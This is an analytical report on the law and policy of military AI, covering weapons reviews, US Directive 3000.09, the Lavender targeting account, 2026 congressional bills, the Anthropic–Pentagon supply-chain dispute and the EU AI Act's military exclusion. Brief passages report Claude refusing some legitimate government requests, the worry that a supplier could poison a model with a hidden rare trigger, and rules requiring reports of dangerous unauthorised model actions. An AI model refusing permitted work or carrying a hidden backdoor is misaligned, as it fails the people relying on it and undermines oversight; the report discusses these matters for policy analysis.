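The questions suit a shell or a rifle, whose effects engineers can measure on a test range. The person holding a rifle has to tell a soldier from a farmer, so a lawyer reviewing the rifle doesn't need to ask whether it can. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that job, so the lawyer needs to know its error rates in the conditions where the army will use it. Suppose a drone misidentifies 1 vehicle in 1,000 in open desert but 1 in 50 in a town. The lawyer could approve it for the desert only, but the unit that launches it has to know about the restriction. A software update could change both error rates. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons again, which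 is hard for an army that updates its drones every week.

A general-purpose model may never get a legal review. An army that buys access to a language model to write reports is buying office software. If a unit later uses the model to rank targets, there is no new purchase to trigger a review. Tools that only recommend targets may also go unreviewed, because a person still decides and another system delivers the bomb.

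The word "method" in Article 36 could cover these cases, since a new way of choosing targets is arguably a new method of warfare. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that states should review some decision-support systems under Article 36. The objection is that armies have always used maps and databases without reviewing them as weapons. States could draw the line by asking whether commanders would attack different targets without the software. Maven's target ranking would then need a review, while a program that formats strike orders would not. But each state interprets the article for itself, so one that regards recommendations as mere information can skip the review.

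### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

Officials begin by classifying the weapon. A weapon that can attack without further human action counts as autonomous even if a person can watch and stop it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

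Both types must pass tests in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or request instructions from the operator. If machine learning or an update changes how the system operates, the department must test it again. Operators need training and an interface they can readily understand.

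Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before the armed forces can field it, the policy under secretary, the vice chairman and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI officials advises them.

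Some systems are exempt from this senior review, and others fall outside the directive altogether.

| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Drone that stays on its marked target after losing its radio link | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Drone that may choose a different target after losing its link | Autonomous, senior review needed |
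| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Autonomous but exempt from senior review |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radar to disrupt | Autonomous but exempt from senior review |
| Software that only recommends targets | Outside the directive, because it is not a weapon system |
| Cyber weapon that chooses which computers to attack | Outside the directive |

Adding a software mode could turn the first drone in the table into the second, and that change would require six approvals from the department's top officials.

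In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. The department must also report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

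Some flexibility is justified because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a rule that made them approve every shot could get them killed. But the phrase is too vague for anyone to show that a commander has broken it. For example, an officer who lets a drone search a city district for a week has still decided where, when and why to use it. The testing rules help only a little, because they test whether the weapon behaves as the commander intended and set no limit on the time or area.

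The department's leaders can rewrite or cancel the directive without a vote in Congress, but they must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. The directive is binding on officials because their superiors can stop a programme or discipline those who ignore the rules. Outsiders have no comparable power to enforce it. A civilian injured abroad would probably fail in a US court, because the law on claims against the government excludes injuries in foreign countries and those caused by wartime combat. Congress can hold hearings or withhold money, but neither gives an injured person a remedy.

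### Britain and China

Britain's policy has a wider scope than the American directive. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the limits within which the weapon operates, so the phrase is about as flexible as the American one. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

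The ministry followed this with an internal directive, *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, including software that supports decisions, and requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for compliance. A tool like Maven would need a risk assessment in Britain even if nobody considered it a weapon. But the ministry supervises itself, and ministers can change the policy without an act of Parliament.

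China has published diplomatic papers but no equivalent of the American directive. In a 2021 position paper, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and to make sure that people can suspend them at any time. Its 2022 working paper, submitted to the Geneva talks, distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control for its entire task, cannot be stopped once launched, attacks indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

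If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. The Russian swarm described earlier would not qualify if its operators could switch it off. China would therefore give up very little by renouncing such weapons. The Chinese military may have stricter internal rules, but it does not publish them, so outsiders cannot compare its conduct with them.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

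The most detailed public account of AI-supported targeting is *"Lavender"*, an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. It describes an Israeli system of that name used in Gaza and is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputes important parts of the account.

According to the officers, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Human judgment entered at several points:

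- Intelligence staff chose the examples from which the system learned and the score above which it marked someone.
- After checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct, the army allowed officers to rely on the list.
- An officer checked each person before an attack. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure that the target was male.
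- Commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept. Two of the officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks.
- The army chose when and how to attack, often bombing people in their homes.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must examine each target independently to make sure an attack complies with international law.

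If the officers are right, people made important decisions about the system as a whole but hardly any about the individuals it marked. Checking the target's sex does little to reduce a 10% error rate. Suppose 10 of 100 names are wrong and one of those 10 is a woman. The check removes her and leaves 9 mistakes among 99 names, or about 9%.

The officers also said that superiors kept pressing them for more targets. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. That is a lot of work but possible for a modern army, which suggests that the pace was at least partly a choice. A target's location can go out of date within hours, but officers could have examined in advance the evidence that he was a militant.

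The American artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" on Maven's recommendations had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review of either system, because a person approved the targets and neither system was itself a weapon.

### The Senate's text for fiscal 2027

Congress can make binding rules for the US military without the consensus that the parties in Geneva need, and usually does so in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. On 10 June 2026, a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's model, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. The draft would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the draft became law, the Pentagon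 could no longer cancel those requirements on its own.

The draft retains "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more detailed system requirements. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise the system, intervene, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The system must record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Arms Control Association notes that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

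The bill would prohibit AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The new requirements still depend on that undefined phrase, so if a department decides for itself what is appropriate, it also decides what the law prohibits.

The bill also requires commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The committee took large parts of the text from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have guaranteed human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". That wording would let a weapon's design determine how much responsibility people have for it, when the rule should restrict the design. Kelly's proposal also defined the use of force as kinetic,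 which leaves out cyber attacks.

The committee relied more heavily on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. A U.S. Senate draft (2026) on Coons's website would have the department categorise every autonomous weapon and AI capability, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its personnel and to civilians. Inspectors could then at least compare the written category with what operators do.

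In a case like Lavender, records of target selection would have let investigators see a person's score, the evidence behind it and how often the system was wrong. But such records do not show whether an officer read them.

A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, deals with this problem more directly. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it becomes law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. Under this rule, a quick check of the target's sex would no longer be enough. The rule could be hard to apply because AI may already have sorted the drone footage or intercepted calls that an officer uses as independent evidence. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses,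 and the "or" would let a commander choose oversight without approving each attack.

Language from a House Armed Services subcommittee also applies beyond weapons to systems used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. (Weaponeering means choosing the type and number of weapons for a target.) That language would cover Maven. The full House committee's version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and an update of the department's policy, according to the magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

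The Senate text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has stricter reporting rules for large AI contractors. Contractors would have to notify the defence secretary within 72 hours of learning of an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights or dangerous unauthorised actions by a model. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the House and Senate armed services committees. This would inform Congress of problems that the department might not discover itself.

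### Nuclear weapons and the gaps in the bill

The Senate text would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in a non-binding statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A law would bind the US military but not China.

The ban does not cover the information a president would use to make the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that proposal, according to the Arms Control Association. A president who believes enemy missiles are on their way may have only minutes to respond. If AI has assessed the warning and selected the targets, the president still makes the final decision but has little time to question the software's conclusions.

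The text also prohibits using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law. The Arms Control Association considers the text's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

### Still not law in December

The House passed its version of the authorisation act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate has not passed its own. A motion to begin debate there won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise by mid-November, and *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described the talks as still under way on 28 November. No final version had become law by 4 December, so the Senate's rules on AI remain a proposal.

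The main obstacles to passing the bills have little to do with AI. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names the size of the defence budget as the biggest dispute, followed by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. If Congress passes nothing before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so he could reintroduce the rules he helped write.

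The Pentagon is building an organisation to use autonomous weapons. A memo published on 3 December sets milestones to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The department plans to have a candidate ready for the president to nominate by early January, about when the Senate's rules on these weapons could expire.

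## Military contracts and the limits a supplier may set

Until Congress passes rules like the Senate's, a supplier's contract can restrict the US military more tightly than the law does. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 permits them with senior approval. But a company can sell a model on condition that the buyer not use it in such weapons. This condition is binding because the supplier can sue or end the contract if the buyer breaks it. However, it covers only that company's product and ends when the contract does.

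Anthropic set two limits on the military use of its model Claude. The resulting dispute led to the first court rulings on what the US government may do to an AI company that refuses to drop such limits.

### How a supplier enforces a limit

A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals work even on a classified network, where the company cannot monitor users. But the model has only the information users give it, so it may refuse legitimate work or help with a forbidden project whose purpose they conceal. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

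A provider can also monitor use. Safeguards on commercial Claude detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Other limits exist only in written policy. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that Anthropic could not enforce this policy technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. The company would have learned of a breach only if the department, a contractor or a leaker told it. Even then, it could not have altered or shut down a model it had already delivered,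 though it could have gone to court, ended the contract or stopped supplying newer models.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar awards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). Anthropic's two limits were already in force, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

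That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to eWeek, Anthropic objected in particular to the bulk processing of commercial location and web-browsing data. US agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not have resolved this objection.

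The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have any say in its operations. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said the company's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

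eWeek traces the rift to a raid in January 2026, in which US special forces used Claude while capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The court record shows that the argument over contract terms had begun months earlier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help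 the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then told all companies that do business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The next day, the United States began its strikes on Iran while Claude was still part of Maven. That probably did not breach Anthropic's limits, since officers approved the targets.

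Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than the value of its July agreement, which was at most $100 million a year on average.

### Two designations, two rulings

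Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Challenges under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a 2018 supply-chain law, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so the company filed one case there. It challenged the other designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, before Judge Lin in California, where it also contested Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
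|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the department consider milder measures? | No sign that it did | A clean break was reasonable |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a contract dispute |
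| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 deals with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It backed away from this claim after the company presented evidence that it has no access to models it has delivered. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence of such a plan and noted that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. Testing would reveal most refusals, though a dishonest developer could hide one that only a rare trigger would produce. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

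She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo justifying the designation complained about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government could still have won on this point by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. It could not show this, partly because it had worked with the company under the same limits for two years. The government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin ruled for the government on one constitutional claim about the president's powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

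In Washington, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. Contrary to some reports, the ruling did not overturn Lin's March preliminary injunction, because that injunction covered the other designation.

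The final ruling went against Anthropic by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority found no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded the company because it rejected a contract term.

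The contract dispute is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to end its own use of Claude, but not for requiring an aircraft parts maker to stop using Claude for its payroll. Lin ruled on that wider boycott, while the D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion. This difference may explain some of their disagreement about motive.

### The meaning of "manipulate"

The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but § 4713 is broader. It covers harmful acts by anyone. The list begins with sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions and extracting data, and ends with the phrase "or otherwise manipulate", which applies to a product's design or operation. The majority read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense, "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so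 on this reading it manipulates Claude's design and operation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because § 3252 refers to an adversary and to subversion.

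Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She applied a traditional principle of interpretation, under which a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed before it. Suppose a museum forbids visitors and staff to "steal, maliciously damage or otherwise handle" the exhibits. A curator who lifts a vase to dust it has handled it, but most people would read the rule as covering only wrongful handling. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, incorrectly describes her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition.

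The wording gives some support to each side. Not everything on the list is hostile, since people extract data for innocent reasons, and Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But every supplier arranges its product's design, so the majority's definition covers almost every supplier. The National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. The government would still have to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But the court deferred to Hegseth on those points too, so these requirements may do little to restrain a determined official.

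The two courts also focused on different parts of Anthropic's system. Lin stressed that the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were purely contractual. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In its April order, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The company's evidence that it cannot affect a delivered model addresses only the period after delivery, and training takes place before then.

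The ruling gives suppliers a reason to weaken safeguards. Built-in refusals are the only safeguard that works where a supplier cannot watch its customer, but the majority treated them as manipulation. A company that wants to avoid a designation may rely on contract terms instead, even though it might never learn of a breach. Those terms may not prevent a designation either, since the judges also accepted the Pentagon's fear of what Anthropic might build into Claude later.

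Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In the latest known step, the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

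Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it. The § 4713 ban covers products used "as part of the performance" of a contract, and a contractor may not know whether that includes, for example, its accounting software. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products entirely. If many do, the ban will produce part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

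### What OpenAI, Google and others agreed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and later published some of the terms. They allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause adds little to the department's existing rules, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

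After public criticism, the two sides added a clause in March 2026 that forbids the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The clause is close to one of the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. Because it covers only "intentional" use, it could still allow surveillance that officials describe as incidental to another purpose.

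OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, which makes them hard to use on a drone that may lose its connection. OpenAI also controls its safety filters and assigns employees with security clearances to the work. These measures could reveal or prevent some breaches that Anthropic would have missed, because it no longer saw how Claude Gov was used after delivering it. But an employee who sees a request to analyse satellite images may not know what the military will do with the answer. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since he runs a competing company that had just lost the Pentagon's business.

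xAI had accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly adds that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. A statement of what a product is intended for is weaker than a prohibition, and without a veto or any way to check, Google could do little if the Pentagon ignored it. On 1 May, the department announced agreements covering classified networks with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. All of them permit "lawful operational use". The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell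 whether some suppliers obtained better terms than others.

Google's position has changed the most. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google still did other military work, and in 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

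In February 2025, Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

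Google's 2018 list was a non-binding commitment. Google could delete it by editing a web page, and no one, including its employees, could enforce it. A contract term is harder to remove because the customer has to agree, but this protects the limit only while the supplier wants to keep it. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits when its customer asked to remove them.

### Who should set the limit?

The first argument for the government is that voters can remove a president whose military policy they oppose, but they cannot remove Amodei. Katsas similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". If a supplier forbade the use of its model to defend a particular ally, many people who admire Anthropic's limits would say that a company should not make foreign policy. They need a reason to treat Anthropic's limits differently, other than agreeing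 with them.

One reply is that declining to sell something is different from making policy. In 2016, the US drug company Pfizer restricted distribution of some of its medicines so that prisons could not use them in executions. Executions were lawful, and states that wanted to continue them looked for other drugs and suppliers. Anthropic likewise could not stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and he proved it within weeks. A refusal comes close to a veto only if nobody else can provide a comparable product. This was partly true of Claude in early 2026, because Anthropic had been the first developer of leading models to put them on classified networks, and replacing them would take months.

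Military users also need tools that work when they are under attack. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty would grow if a command post combined models from five suppliers, each with its own restrictions.

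This is a strong objection to hidden refusals and to arrangements that require an officer to call a company for permission during a battle. It is much weaker against a limit that both sides know about when they sign. A contract can list exceptions, such as missile defence. It can also require the supplier to disclose every restriction trained into the model and to give several months' notice before ending service. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic's proposal for exceptions was badly designed, but the two sides could have fixed it without dropping the limit.

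Suppliers know their products better than buyers do. Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in many settings, so its warning about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons resembles an aircraft manufacturer's limit on how much a plane can carry. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon also tests Claude and knows far more about combat. The two sides could settle a disagreement about reliability with a test they both accept, and Anthropic would have to drop that objection once the model passed.

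Anthropic refuses mass surveillance on other grounds, telling Reuters that it regards domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A more accurate model would make such surveillance more effective and, on this view, worse. Anthropic has no special expertise in constitutional rights, so its refusal has to rely on its freedom to decide what it sells.

A supplier's freedom to set limits matters more when the law is out of date. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" agrees in advance to whatever the law permits later. The customer also has a lot of influence over what counts as lawful, because the Pentagon can change its own directive and government lawyers decide whether a secret programme is legal, often without any court hearing a challenge. Defenders of the clause reply that Congress should close gaps in the law, but Congress can still do so while a supplier declines to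 take part.

Anthropic has supporters in both defense and technology. Former service secretaries filed a brief in support of the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The government has also kept ties with Anthropic. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos, a new model with advanced cyber abilities. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to two newer models.

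On balance, a supplier should be free to refuse a lawful use if it does so openly and the government can buy elsewhere. The government should be free to stop buying from the supplier in response. It goes too far when it tries to cut the company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military, because a supplier that risks ruin by refusing is no longer free to refuse. The argument for letting a supplier approve exceptions during an operation is weak, since officers can't wait for a company to decide.

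Even a supplier that is free to refuse can do little to restrain an army that can buy from others. Anthropic's two limits stopped mattering to the Pentagon's plans once enough of Anthropic's competitors had accepted "lawful operational use". A statute would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and would still apply after the contract ended.

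## Civil AI laws and their exclusion of military use

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers every company selling AI in the European Union but excludes military use. It bans a few practices, requires testing and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws on the most powerful models. All four are civil laws that address weapons by making developers consider how somebody might misuse a model.

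### What Article 2(3) excludes

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies, so a contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is also exempt.

*Recital 24* of the European Union's AI Act gives the lawmakers' reasons for excluding military and national security uses. Recitals guide courts but are not binding in themselves. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence falls under a separate part of the treaty, in which governments usually have to agree unanimously. The lawmakers also considered public international law a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

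The EU's Court of Justice reads security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep customer data, it held that a security measure falls outside EU law only if the state carries it out by itself. EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act conflicts with this ruling because it also exempts private companies, and that the court's case law takes precedence over the Act.

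This is a good argument for reading "exclusively" strictly, but a weaker one for ignoring the words about private companies. In 2020, the court stopped governments from avoiding a law that already applied to telecoms companies. When the EU's legislators wrote the AI Act, they were deciding what a new law would cover, and they could have left out military contractors for policy reasons alone. Until the court rules on the clause, the European Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to apply it, and Vogiatzoglou expects national approaches to differ.

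### One system and three buyers

If a company develops software that finds vehicles and people in drone footage and sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply. It therefore does not require the company to test the software's accuracy or document its training data, or the army to keep records of what the software detects.

The company then sells the same software to the border police, who use it to spot people crossing at night. The Act now applies, because a supplier that sells a system for both military and law-enforcement purposes has to comply. If the army had lent the police its own copy, the police would have been responsible for compliance. The software is also high-risk, because the Act lists detecting people in border control as a high-risk use. The company therefore has to manage risks, test accuracy, document the data, and design the software so that it keeps logs and a person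 can oversee it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 2(3). If the company lawfully sells one unit before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. It is unclear whether the earlier sale to the army would count. Under the 2024 text, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

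A government could try to avoid the Act by describing border surveillance as national security, as campaign groups fear. The Court of Justice distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. Watching for irregular crossings is a permanent task and fits public security. Searching for members of a terrorist cell expected to cross that week could count as national security, even if the police use the same cameras and software. Vogiatzoglou points out that a supplier cannot know at the time of sale when one kind of threat will turn into the other.

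Finally, a mountain rescue service buys the software to look for missing hikers. The Act applies to this use too, but the software is probably not high-risk, so the company and the rescuers have few duties. They would have many more if the service used it to decide which emergency calls get a helicopter first, because the Act classes that use as high-risk. If the army later adopted the rescuers' version, the army's use would be exempt, but the Act would still cover the company's civilian sales.

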